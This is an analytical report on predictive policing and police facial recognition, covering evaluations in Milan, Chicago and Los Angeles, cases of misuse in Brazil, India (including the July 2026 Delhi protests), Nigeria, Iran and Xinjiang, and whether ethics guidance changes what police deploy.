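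Mastrobuoni (2019), in *Crime is Terribly Revealing*, studied about 2,200 robberies between 2008 and mid-2011 in a city with two police forces, the Polizia, which had the software, and the Carabinieri, which did not. The forces swapped sectors of the city about every six hours, so which one handled a robbery was nearly random. They were about equally likely to solve the first robbery in a series, when the software had no pattern to work from. The Polizia were 8 percentage points more likely to solve later ones, a large gain given that the two forces together solved only about 14 per cent of robberies.

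Another comparison supports this. KeyCrime's operators updated the predictions about a day after each robbery, because they waited to interview the victims. The Polizia's advantage appeared only after an update. If it were simply the better force, it should have done better before the update too.

It is less certain that the software also reduced robberies. Milan's monthly rate of bank robberies dropped from about 1.4 to 0.5 per 100,000 residents over the period, while comparable cities did not have the same reversal. But robberies had been unusually high in Milan, so some fall was likely anyway. Mastrobuoni had no declared stake in the software, though he relied on data and explanations from the police, and Venturi later became the company's chief executive.

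The conditions in Milan were also favourable. Shops reported nearly all robberies, about 80 per cent had cameras, and 60 per cent of the offenders whom officers had linked to an earlier robbery struck again within a week. Few crimes share these features. Police also use KeyCrime to find whoever committed a robbery that has already happened, so it is closer to detective work than to a list of people who might offend.

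### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013, Chicago's police used arrest records to build a list of people they considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The idea was that violence spreads through social networks. If police arrested Ali with Ben, and had earlier arrested Ben with a man who was later murdered, Ali's risk score went up, even if Ali had never met the murdered man. The first Strategic Subjects List had 426 names. Local commanders were meant to offer these people help and warn them about the consequences of violence.

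*Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on Chicago's list with similar people who were not on it. Being listed did not change a person's chance of being shot, according to the BBC's *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*, and the city's homicide trend did not change either. But listed people were 2.88 times as likely as their counterparts to be arrested for a shooting. The evaluators thought closer police surveillance might explain this, since they found no sign that the list had made people more violent, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Individuals*. Officers had received little practical direction on what to do with the names.

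Only three of the 405 people murdered in the following year were on the list, according to an article by one of the evaluators that the AI Incident Database reproduces. In a city of 2.7 million, a person on the list was nearly 50 times as likely to be murdered as the average resident, but the average risk was so low that 423 of the 426 people listed were not murdered that year. A longer list would include more of the victims, but also even more people who will never be involved in a killing.

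Chicago next tried the long list, and later versions of its model had scored 313,513 people by March 2019, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The model scored people arrested for minor non-violent offences but not people who had been wounded in a shooting and never arrested. The city's inspector general objected that relying on arrests had "effectively punished individuals" for crimes no court had convicted them of.

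The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* reports that the police spent ten years and $3.8 million in federal grants on the models. It also criticises unreliable scores, poor training and weak controls. The inspector general published the report in January 2020, after the police had already decided to stop using the scores when the grant ran out in 2019. The report let the public learn what had gone wrong, but it did not end the programme. Where no outside body can demand the records, a force could keep a list of such scores for decades, and the people on it might never find out.

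### How a feedback loop works

The Chicago scores depended on arrests, which partly reflect where officers go and whom they stop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proves mathematically that a forecasting system relying on such data can keep sending police back to the same neighborhoods, whatever the true crime rate.

The argument uses an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, and one patrol. The urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, red for North and black for South. Someone draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime there, that person adds another ball of the same colour.

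Suppose first that the districts have equal crime, and a patrol finds an offence on half its visits to either one. The police have worked more in North, so the urn starts with 60 red balls for North and 40 black balls for South. Of the next 100 patrols, about 60 go to North and find 30 crimes, and about 40 go to South and find 20. The urn now holds 90 red and 60 black, which is still a 60 to 40 split after 50 new records. The data can never correct the original imbalance, because the old records determine where the police patrol.

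The loop gets worse if one district really has more crime. Suppose a patrol finds an offence on 60 per cent of visits to North and 40 per cent of visits to South, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. If patrols were proportional to crime, North would get 60 per cent of them. The table shows the typical path, ignoring random variation.

| Patrols sent so far | Recorded crimes, North | Recorded crimes, South | Share of patrols going to North |
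|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| about 190 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| about 630 | 270 | 90 | 75% |
| about 1,400 | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| about 19,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

North's share passes 60 per cent and keeps rising towards 100, because North receives more patrols and each patrol there finds more crime. By the last row, North has ten times as much recorded crime as South, although it has only 1.5 times as much actual crime.

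Ensign and Friedler's remedy changes the data that police feed into the software, so a force could use it without access to the code. It gives less weight to crimes found where a patrol was likely to be anyway. For example, a force could divide each crime found by the chance of sending a patrol there. If North gets 80 per cent of patrols, a crime found there counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and one found in South counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. On average, each patrol then adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.6 to North's total and 0.2 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 to South's, so the records move back towards the true split of 60 to 40.

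Using crimes that victims report also helps, but Ensign and Friedler find that without such a correction, these reports weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. To make the correction, a force must know how likely it was to patrol each place and log its patrols honestly. The Markup asked 38 American departments for patrol records, and only Plainfield supplied more than a day or two of them.

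### Why arrests in Los Angeles did not change

PredPol's two academic founders and a colleague later examined arrests from the Los Angeles trial. They found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of those arrested between days with software maps and days with analysts' maps. This finding and the urn model's result can both be right.

The Los Angeles software learned from burglaries and vehicle crime, not drug arrests, so the feedback loop should be weak. The trial also lasted only five to eight months in each division, while the imbalance in the worked example keeps growing over thousands of patrols.

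The analysts used the same police records as the software, so both could have sent officers disproportionately to the same communities. The founders' result suggests that the software did not worsen the ethnic pattern of arrests, but it does not show that the existing pattern was fair. A country whose police already concentrate on a minority could get the same result and still have a serious problem.

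In an earlier investigation of 38 American jurisdictions, The Markup found that Geolitica's forecasts fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with more poor, Black and Latino residents. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, though, arrest rates in the forecast areas were about the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day, so police may often have ignored the forecasts. A more disciplined force that followed them could therefore do more harm with the same software.

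An unnecessary patrol can also do harm. In one study, Black and Latino boys whom police had stopped later suffered more distress and committed more delinquent acts. A wrong forecast can therefore lead to stops that contribute to the crime it predicted.

### Where the records are patchy

Training the software on victims' reports, as the Toolkit suggests, introduces another error if victims in some districts are less likely to report crimes. Suppose two districts each have 100 robberies a month. Victims report 60 of them in the first district but only 20 in the second, where they fear the police or the local gang. The software will rate the first district three times as dangerous, and patrols will go where people already trust the police.

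In 2021, Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova simulated crime in Bogotá, using survey data on how many people in each district had been victims of crime and how many had told the police. They then ran a common type of hot-spot forecast on the simulated reports. The forecast moved some hot spots from districts with much crime and little reporting to districts with less crime and more reporting. The simulation shows what the software would do with such records, not what Bogotá's police did. The same error could affect any country where trust in the police varies between districts, and it probably does most harm to people the police already neglect.

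Extra patrols may also achieve less than American studies suggest. In 2016 Bogotá's authorities took part in a randomised trial on 1,919 high-crime streets. For eight months, some streets had twice the usual police patrols, some had better city services such as street lighting and cleaning, some had both and some had neither. The economist Christopher Blattman and colleagues found only modest direct effects, and some crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to nearby streets. They ruled out a total fall in crime of more than about 2 to 3 per cent. Homicides and rapes may have fallen by more, about 5 per cent, but that result was less certain. The city chose the streets without a predictive system, but a better forecast would not stop thieves from moving to nearby streets.

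Delhi's police announced a crime mapping and prediction system called CMAPS in 2015. In a 2020 study of how the force collected its data, Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan concluded that biases in how officers gathered and recorded information would carry over into the system's maps. Four years after the announcement, the public still knew little about the system's effects, partly because India's freedom of information law makes broad exceptions for the police. Outsiders could not check Delhi's forecasts as they had Plainfield's, where they learned about the software through a public records request and an unprotected server.

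Uruguay's experience was more encouraging. Its interior ministry tried PredPol in Montevideo, compared it with the crime maps its own staff produced, and dropped it after finding no advantage. This required analysts who could make the comparison and officials willing to accept the result, but no ban or court order. Buyers in weaker states could run the same comparison.

Argentina's security ministry created a unit for AI in security in July 2024 by ministerial resolution, without a new law from Congress. Its tasks include using machine learning on past crime data to predict future crimes, monitoring social media, and analysing security camera footage with facial recognition. Combining these tasks in one unit is risky, since the evidence on burglary forecasts does not show whether police can identify future offenders from their social media posts. A unit that can both predict crimes and monitor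 social media may also be tempted to treat a planned protest as a predicted crime.

Strong institutions do not guarantee careful use either. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three quarters of UK police forces had used crime prediction tools, mostly to rank places, and that 11 forces had scored individuals. It argued that the tools reinforced racial discrimination and called for a ban. The report is useful evidence on how widely police use prediction and on the quality of the data, but it cannot show whether the tools reduce crime, because Amnesty did not compare crime in similar areas with and without them.

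### What this means where oversight is weak

The trials of forecasting software took place in the United States, Britain, Italy and Uruguay, all countries with working courts. None involved a police force that no outside body could inspect. They mainly measured crime, cleared cases and arrests, which would not show whether officers used a forecast map as an excuse for illegal searches or extortion. RAND did list better community relations among the successes in Shreveport, but officers there worked under commanders who expected an outside evaluation.

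A force with poor records has little reason to buy software that predicts where crime will happen. The American trials provide no firm evidence that such software prevents more crime than an ordinary map does, and its greater accuracy in Los Angeles and Kent depended on prompt and reasonably complete crime reports. A poor force could plot a year of reported burglaries on a free map, send marked cars to the blocks with the most burglaries, and use a victim survey to find districts where people do not report crime. Its patrols would still need supervision, because officers can abuse people whichever kind of map they use. But the force would not be paying for a system whose workings a supplier keeps secret, and a journalist or councillor could understand how it chose the streets.

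There is a stronger case for testing software such as KeyCrime in a poor country, at least for crimes that victims reliably report and the same offenders repeat. But police could also use it to find people for other reasons. The details that link two robberies, such as a face, a jacket or a motorcycle, could also show that the same person attended two demonstrations. Limiting the software to a list of specified crimes would help only if someone outside the police could examine the searches.

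The case for predictive policing is weakest for person-based lists, some of which the EU has banned. Chicago's list did not protect the people on it or reduce homicides, even though the city had outside evaluators and an inspector general. In a state where police can detain someone for weeks before a judge sees the case, a high score could harm a person far more than it did in Chicago.

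## What police have done with AI where checks are weak

Where nobody runs trials, most of what the public knows about police AI comes from journalists, public defenders, freedom of information requests and people officers stopped by mistake. The record is fullest for Brazil and India, where some institutions can still make the police answer questions, and thinnest for Oman. More documented abuses may reflect better scrutiny as well as worse policing, so the number of known cases is a poor way to rank countries.

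### Brazil

Brazilian police use live facial recognition mainly to find people with outstanding arrest warrants. CESeC, a research centre in Rio de Janeiro, once counted at least 195 projects, with some in every state, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), the centre's later study with the Federal Public Defender's Office (DPU), counted 337 active projects that could watch 81 million people. By September 2025 the totals were 442 projects and 87 million people, according to *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to Congress by Nunes, the centre's coordinator. Part of the increase may come from better counting. A 2019 justice ministry order also contributed by letting states spend national public security funds on the technology.

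Researchers recorded 151 arrests made using facial recognition in Brazil between June and October 2019, according to the news site Brasil de Fato. Just over half were in the state of Bahia and 37 per cent in Rio de Janeiro, and most of the people arrested were small-time drug dealers. CESeC found 184 such arrests for the whole of 2019, and more than 90 per cent were of Black people. It had found 509 by 2022, but its coordinator thinks the true number is much higher, according to Rápido no Ar.

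The racial pattern is too strong for population alone to explain. In the 2022 census, Bahia was about 80 per cent Black and Rio de Janeiro about 58 per cent, so if the arrests had matched each state's population, about two thirds would have been of Black people. Faulty software is one possible cause. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) cites research that found error rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. But most of these arrests were probably of people who had warrants. In those cases the software worked, and the pattern came from whom the police had pursued before and where they put the cameras, which more accurate software would not change.

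According to the public defender's study, more than half of the stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil were of the wrong person. Stops that lead nowhere seldom leave a public record, so the true share could be higher or lower.

João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a Black personal trainer, was one of the people wrongly stopped. In April 2024 police took him out of the crowd at a football final in Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe state, after a facial recognition camera flagged him. They released him after checking his documents. He described the experience on social media, and Sergipe suspended the system.

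Brasil de Fato reports a similar case in Rio de Janeiro. Police went straight to a man named Natan near Bonsucesso station and, after some time, showed him the photograph that had prompted the stop. It showed a man with a head wound, apparently inside a police station. Natan said it was not him, and the officers eventually agreed. When he asked why they had picked him, they pointed to a camera across from the station. A lawyer friend advised him by phone throughout, and the stop might have lasted much longer for someone without that help.

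On paper, Brazil has fairly good checks, including independent courts, public prosecutors and a data protection law. But the data protection law exempts public security, leaving it to a separate statute that Congress had not passed when these arrests took place. The AI bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 would ban live face identification in public, with exceptions including one for carrying out arrest warrants. Since warrants are the main reason Brazilian police scan crowds, that exception could leave most current practice untouched. Sergipe's suspension followed publicity about one man, while the number of projects elsewhere kept rising.

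### India: from missing children to riots

In January 2018 the Delhi High Court directed police to use facial recognition for one purpose, finding missing children. In February 2020, violence in north-east Delhi killed 53 people, most of them Muslims, after months of protest over a citizenship law. Police ran footage of the violence through the facial recognition software to look for suspects.

That March, India's home minister told parliament that the software had identified more than 1,900 people, partly by comparing footage with photographs from voter cards and driving licences. In February 2021 Delhi's police commissioner attributed 231 of about 1,800 riot arrests to the software, or roughly one in eight. Of these, 137 came from matches with police records and 94 from driving licence photographs. Civil liberties groups accused the police of siding against Muslims during the riots. If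 they were right, the software helped extend an investigation that was already biased.

India's national facial recognition system had a weak legal basis. The home ministry traced it to a 2009 Cabinet note, which Carnegie Endowment (2020) describes as a procedural document rather than a law. India's Supreme Court had recognised a right to privacy in 2017, and the state can limit that right only through a law with a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

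The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, asked Delhi police which law authorised their facial recognition software, whether they had sought a legal opinion, and whether they had assessed its effect on privacy. Panoptic's *RTI to Delhi Police on Facial Recognition* reproduces the request. The police refused several times and answered only after the group appealed to the Central Information Commission, according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*. In replies dated 25 July 2022, the police said they treat a similarity score above 80 per cent as a positive match, but gave no reason for choosing that threshold.

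Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* explains that an 80 per cent score measures only how alike the software finds two images. It is not the probability that they show the same person, and it is not an accuracy rate, although some newspapers reported it as one. To decide how much weight to give the score, a court would need to know how often two different people score above 80, which cannot be worked out from the threshold alone.

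Police call a match below 80 per cent a "false positive", yet they may still pursue the person if other evidence supports it. Deccan Herald's *80% accuracy in facial recognition database is a positive match* reports that police say they also investigate matches above 80 per cent before taking legal action. This is a sensible safeguard if the investigating officers have not already made up their minds. Outlook India's *Why Delhi Police's Facial Recognition Mechanism To Nab Accused Raises Concern* reports that the replies also showed police had not assessed the effect on privacy.

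### Delhi, July 2026

In the summer of 2026, tens of thousands of students gathered at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual protest site, after authorities voided a medical entrance exam whose paper had leaked. A satirical movement called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) led the protest. Inzamam and Kar (2026), in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, report that police brought street cameras with AI software, a surveillance tower, drones, hired photographers, an officer in camera-equipped smart glasses, and a van named Ikshana whose eight cameras matched faces to police databases in real time. Police also used tear gas, pellet guns and bamboo sticks against the crowd.

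*Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that four facial recognition units stood at the site's entrances and exits. Police sources said the system did not use Aadhaar, the national identity database, and looked only for wanted people, absconders, "history-sheeters" and "Bad Characters". Police use the last two labels for people they consider habitual offenders and keep files on, and neither label requires a current warrant.

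The police defended the system before the Supreme Court on 18 August. Their affidavit called it a proportionate way to keep order and denied "indiscriminate surveillance", Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said the list covers people accused of serious offences, not traffic violations. Between 20 and 26 July the system identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each.

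The defence has two weaknesses. Nobody at the protest can avoid the scan, even if police delete the other faces at once. The list also includes people who have been accused but not convicted, and in a country where police often open criminal cases against protesters, some of them may well be accused of offences at earlier protests.

The figure of 2,873 also shows only who was at the protest sites. Open Magazine's *Delhi Police identifies 2,873 people with criminal records at student protest sites* (2026) reports that officers were still investigating whether those people took part in the violence. Police were meanwhile increasing their monitoring of social media and removing abusive posts about the prime minister, which has little to do with finding absconders.

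Some of the intimidation did not need AI. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told Inzamam and Kar that he saw police at metro stations detaining students they recognised from footage by their bags or masks, which an officer can do from memory. "I always felt watched," he said. This is one person's account, but it fits the pattern that visible surveillance frightens people whatever software is behind it.

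India still had no dedicated law on facial recognition in July 2026, according to Kava and Karunakaran in *Delhi Police's AI surveillance network and why it's under scrutiny*. A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of parliament, has asked the Supreme Court to stop the scanning of peaceful assemblies until parliament passes one. His petition claims that police had earlier said the tool was only for tracing missing people and identifying the dead, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). On 3 November, the Court issued notice on a challenge to face scanning at protest sites, according to Jain's *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place* (2026). Scanning continued, and a digest published the next day, Crow's Nest's *Southampton police deploy facial recognition* (2026), links to a report that Delhi police had sent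 a face-scanning van to check market crowds before Diwali.

### How many matches are wrong

Delhi police have given the number of people their system identified, but that number is hard to interpret without a false-match rate. That rate can depend on the size of the watchlist, as the UK's National Physical Laboratory showed in a 2023 evaluation of the live facial recognition system that police in London and South Wales used. At the recommended setting, the software picked out 89 per cent of the listed people who walked past. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 60,000 when the watchlist had 1,000 faces, and one in 6,000 when it had 10,000. The software compares each passer-by with every face on the list, so a longer list creates more chances for a mistake.

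Take the same crowd as in the opening example, 100,000 people of whom ten are on the list.

| Faces on the watchlist | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 9 | about 2 | one in six |
| 10,000 | about 9 | about 17 | two in three |

The system does well with the short list, but with the longer one most of the people officers stop are the wrong people, even though the software, cameras and crowd are the same. If errors kept rising in proportion to the list's length, a list of a million faces would produce about 1,700 wrong alerts in the same crowd. It would also produce more correct alerts, because more of the crowd would be on it.

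Police can reduce wrong alerts by raising the threshold, but they then miss more of the people they want. Lowering it increases wrong alerts, which in the British test fell more heavily on Black people at lower settings. Some people also face a higher risk of repeated errors. Someone who looks like a wanted man may be flagged every time he passes, and a student who attends a protest for two weeks passes the cameras many times, with a chance of a wrong alert each time.

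To estimate how many of the 2,873 in Delhi were mistakes, an outsider would need the length of the list, the threshold for live scanning, and the number of alerts that officers checked and rejected. Without these figures, there could be a handful of mistakes or many hundreds.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's best-known camera network is Sergek, which a local company, Korkem Telecom, began running in the capital in 2017 with equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Dahua. It later spread to Almaty and other cities. It was used mainly to catch traffic offences by reading number plates, but the government was also interested in facial recognition. In 2019 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev visited the Chinese camera maker Hikvision and praised a system that could bring up a person's details from their face.

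In January 2022, protests over fuel prices spread from western Kazakhstan to Almaty, where they turned violent. The government cut off the internet, and President Tokayev said he had ordered the security forces to shoot without warning. The official death toll was 238, and police detained around 10,000 people. Human Rights Watch and local groups documented beatings and torture in custody, and prosecutors acknowledged that some detainees had died from this abuse.

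Police used video, and Sergek would be an obvious way to trace people after a riot, but there is little evidence that facial recognition played a large part. The worst abuses were committed with guns and in police cells. An amnesty later in 2022 covered many participants. Courts convicted some officers of torture, but few compared with the number of complaints.

The country now has one of the first general AI laws outside the EU. Tokayev signed it in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts systems by risk and bans some practices, such as manipulating people or scoring them on their social behaviour. Supervision falls largely to a government ministry, which might well discipline a careless company but is less likely to stop its own government's police. The law has been in force for less than a year and has not yet been tested by events like those of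 January 2022.

### Nigeria

Nigeria spends more on surveillance than any other African country that researchers have examined. A 2023 study from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain identified contracts worth at least $2.7 billion between 2013 and 2022. Much of the money went on intercepting phone calls and internet traffic, which does not require AI.

Large spending has not always produced a working system. In 2010 Nigeria's government agreed to a $470 million project with the Chinese company ZTE, funded mostly by a Chinese loan, that included cameras for Abuja and Lagos. Many of the cameras soon stopped working, and legislators have asked several times what became of the money.

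Most documented abuses of protesters and journalists involve simpler methods. In 2020 the Committee to Protect Journalists reported that Nigerian police had used phone records to find people who knew a reporter and then lure the reporter into arrest. That October, young Nigerians protested against a police unit notorious for robbery and torture. Soldiers fired on a crowd at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos, and the central bank obtained a court order freezing the accounts of about 20 people and organisations connected with the protests. The freeze lasted for months, until a court lifted it in early 2021.

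New protests over the cost of living began in August 2024, and the authorities' response did not depend on AI. Amnesty International counted at least 24 deaths, and police arrested more than a thousand people. Prosecutors charged dozens with treason, including children, and dropped the charges against the children in November after a public outcry.

Nigeria has had a data protection act and a commission to enforce it since 2023, but the act exempts much of what police do to investigate crime. Weak limits on police use of data matter more now than they did in 2020, because the Nigeria Police Force is the agency in AI-POL. Searchable records of faces and phones would make it far easier to find the organisers of the next protest, and the force's past conduct gives some idea of how it might treat them.

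### Oman

Of the five countries, Oman is the hardest to assess. Its 2022 data protection law exempts work that the state considers necessary for national security, and it allows for requests from criminal investigators. The sultan chairs the council that oversees the courts. Human rights groups have mostly documented arrests for online posts, and officers need no special software to find someone who posts under their real name.

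No well-documented case shows Omani police using facial recognition or predictive software against particular people, but this is weak evidence that they do not. In Brazil, public defenders and researchers found the mistakes, and in India a campaign group obtained the match threshold by appealing to an independent commission. Few people in Oman are in a position to do either, and critics of the state risk prosecution. UNICRI and INTERPOL assess each agency's readiness, so they may know more about the force's plans than any Omani outside government.

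### Uganda and Iran

Uganda is not in AI-POL or CT TECH+, but its government bought a city-wide camera system while fighting an election. The police spent $126 million on cameras with facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei. The government justified the purchase by pointing to a series of unsolved murders.

In November 2020 police arrested the opposition's presidential candidate, the singer Robert Kyagulanyi, known as Bobi Wine, for breaking virus restrictions at a rally. Protests followed, and security forces killed at least 54 people. Police announced 836 arrests and said the cameras had helped them find some of the suspects. They did not say how many, or how often facial recognition, rather than an officer watching the recordings, had identified them. Many supporters of Wine's party later faced trial in military courts.

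In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan security officers break into Wine's encrypted messages. Huawei denied it. The case often appears in discussions of police AI, but the alleged hacking used spyware, not AI. Uganda passed a data protection law in 2019, but it has not stopped surveillance from growing. By 2023 Human Rights Watch was warning about a new scheme to fit every vehicle with a trackable number plate.

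Iran's police have used cameras to enforce the rule that women cover their hair. An official responsible for enforcement said in 2022 that the government planned to identify women by facial recognition. In April 2023 police began texting warnings to the owners of cars in which cameras or officers had spotted an unveiled woman. In July Amnesty International, citing official figures, reported that the authorities had sent about a million messages, confiscated around 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts.

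Number-plate reading, a much older technique, could have done most of this. A plate identifies the car's owner, not the people in it, so a man may get a warning about his sister and a woman about her passenger. A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran had also installed facial recognition at a university entrance in Tehran and flown drones to look for unveiled women. It described a phone app through which approved members of the public could report a car. The app doesn't need AI, but its reports go into the same system.

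Uganda's cameras began as a response to murder, but Iran used cameras to enforce its dress law for women. More accurate cameras would only help police enforce that law against more women, and Iran's courts did not protect women because the courts applied the law too. A harsher dress law was due to take effect in December 2024, but the government held it back amid fear of unrest. Many women went on ignoring the existing law.

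### Xinjiang

The extreme case is Xinjiang in western China, where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the system's police app and published an analysis of its code in 2019.

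The app instructed officers to investigate people for legal behaviour, such as using too much electricity, no longer using a smartphone or avoiding the neighbours. Many of the rules were simple enough for a spreadsheet to apply. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the app could send an officer to find out why. Calling the whole platform AI therefore exaggerates how advanced it was. AI helped mostly with peripheral tasks, such as recognising faces at checkpoints.

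Official documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 show that the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds. In total, officials confined two thirds of the people on the list within days, without a trial.

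Human Rights Watch concluded that much of this surveillance also appeared to break Chinese law. The law did not stop it, because the local Communist Party leadership had ordered the campaign and the courts answer to the party. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China said in 2019 that everyone in the centres had "graduated", but many people from the region are serving long prison sentences.

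Software did not cause the campaign, but it let the authorities examine millions of people, far more than officers could have followed by hand.

### Does AI add to repression?

Most of these cases have two possible explanations. AI may be a new tool for repression that would have happened anyway, as repression did in Kazakhstan and Nigeria with older methods. Or it may let a government suppress more dissent than it otherwise could. Case histories cannot show which is right, because nobody can observe the same protest with and without the cameras.

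*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), is the best attempt to separate the two. They collected 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news articles, and nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts to 7,837 facial recognition companies and found about 28,000 purchases by police and other security bodies.

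They found that when unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to protest.

Measuring the effect on later protest is harder. Security agencies buy the most AI where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused the unrest. To avoid this problem, the researchers used local weather, such as rain and thunder, which police cannot control. Weather partly determines whether people protest on a given day, especially when protests are already happening elsewhere in China. They tested whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect where security agencies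 already owned more AI.

Where police had a stock of AI one standard deviation above the average, protest-friendly weather added about a quarter fewer incidents, for example about six instead of eight. Where they had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which suggests that the software matters because it makes the footage usable.

Beraja and colleagues then tested other explanations, such as some prefectures being better run or keener on technology. AI that hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies bought made no significant difference to unrest, and neither did a history of earlier protest. They also found that police hired fewer new officers after buying AI and gave a larger share of them desk jobs. This supports the concern that AI removes the limit that a shortage of officers places on surveillance.

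The main estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half, although adjusting for population makes the estimate firmer. The contracts don't show whether police used what they bought. The weather method measures only how AI changes the effect of weather on unrest, so it can't show AI's effect on unrest overall. Prefectures that had bought more AI and cameras had more unrest in average weather, probably because places with more unrest buy more.

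Another difficulty is that police with more AI may also keep protests out of the news, in which case the data would show fewer protests even if the number had not changed. The researchers reply that China does not usually censor reports of local unrest, that their counts resemble those of Radio Free Asia, and that the pattern holds for protests, demands and threats. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

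The study also covers only China, which has a large police force and a government that coordinates its purchases. The researchers claim only that AI accounts for part of China's ability to coerce, not that the country's stability rests mainly on AI. They left provincial contracts out of their main analysis, and almost 40 per cent of Xinjiang's security contracts were provincial, so their results are of little use for understanding the harshest case. A city such as Kampala or Abuja, with fewer working cameras and poorer records, might get much less from the same software.

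Despite those limits, the study is fairly good evidence that AI can itself add to repression. The effect was moderate, and greatest when AI was combined with cameras. It is probably smallest where governments rely on shootings, mass arrests and freezing bank accounts. The drop in protests also doesn't mean that police made more arrests. The software may have led police to the organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they expected it to, and the data cannot distinguish the two.

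### Whether guidance played a part

Abuse in a country that receives guidance does not show that the guidance caused it, and most of the events here came before the guidance. The Toolkit came out in June 2023. The EU Global Threats programme issued its AI-POL factsheet two years later, and the factsheet gives no start date. Brazil's first recorded arrests, the Delhi riots, the unrest in Kazakhstan and the frozen Nigerian accounts came before the Toolkit. The mistaken arrest in Sergipe and Nigeria's 2024 protests came after the Toolkit but before the factsheet.

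The agencies in AI-POL also often differ from those whose conduct is documented. In India, the Central Bureau of Investigation takes part, while the Delhi police scanned the students. In Brazil, the Federal Police co-hosted the project's first leadership workshop, but the police of Bahia, Rio de Janeiro and Sergipe answer to their state governments. Nigeria is the exception, since its participant is the national force, which also polices protests.

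The scanning at Jantar Mantar is the only major case here that clearly came after AI-POL began, and nothing published links the two. The case shows that guidance in one part of a government may not reach another. The Toolkit calls for a human rights impact assessment before police use a system, but according to Rahim's petition, Delhi police have confirmed that they never assessed facial recognition's effect on privacy.

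## Whether written rules change what police deploy

The Delhi police take no part in AI-POL, so their conduct does not show whether its guidance works. A fair test would be whether any force that received the guidance changed, delayed or dropped an AI system as a result. No published study appears to have tested this for AI-POL or the Toolkit.

### What the promoters count

Agencies from 15 countries tried the Toolkit and their comments shaped the 2024 revision, so INTERPOL and UNICRI know that police can work with it. Thousands of officers have had training based on the Toolkit, according to Northeastern Global News' *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically*. Cansu Canca, an ethicist who helped design it, has led a session for 60 American police chiefs.

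Canca starts by asking whether a force needs AI. She advises forces that cannot protect data or check for bias to hold back from ambitious systems. Some chiefs may have taken that advice, but decisions not to buy a system leave little record, so the lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that the Toolkit has no effect. Still, INTERPOL and UNICRI would have good reason to publicize a force that turned down a system because of the Toolkit, and neither has publicly named one.

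UNICRI's Odhran McCarthy told the United Nations event in New York that the AI-POL project pilots the Toolkit in five agencies to see whether it can advance responsible AI in practice. The project could have shown whether written rules change what police deploy if the organisers had listed each agency's AI systems at the start and end and asked the reasons for any difference. The EU Global Threats programme instead promises capacity, insight and awareness. McCarthy summed up the project in one question, "are you ready to use AI?", and the next steps he described were strategies, AI literacy and a leadership course in Rome on AI and digital transformation.

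UNICRI's *Transparency in action* advises police forces to publish risk assessments and the findings of outside evaluations, and to be ready to stop using a system if the public gives good reasons to. UNICRI has not published its own assessment of the Nigerian police.

There is no direct evidence, so the best guide is how police have treated rules with more force behind them. Most documented cases come from the United States and Britain, where journalists and auditors can obtain police records.

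### Bans and the force next door

By 2024, 21 American cities and counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police use of facial recognition. San Francisco did so in 2019 and Austin, Texas, in 2020. In the *Washington Post*, MacMillan (2024) reported that officers in both cities had asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them.

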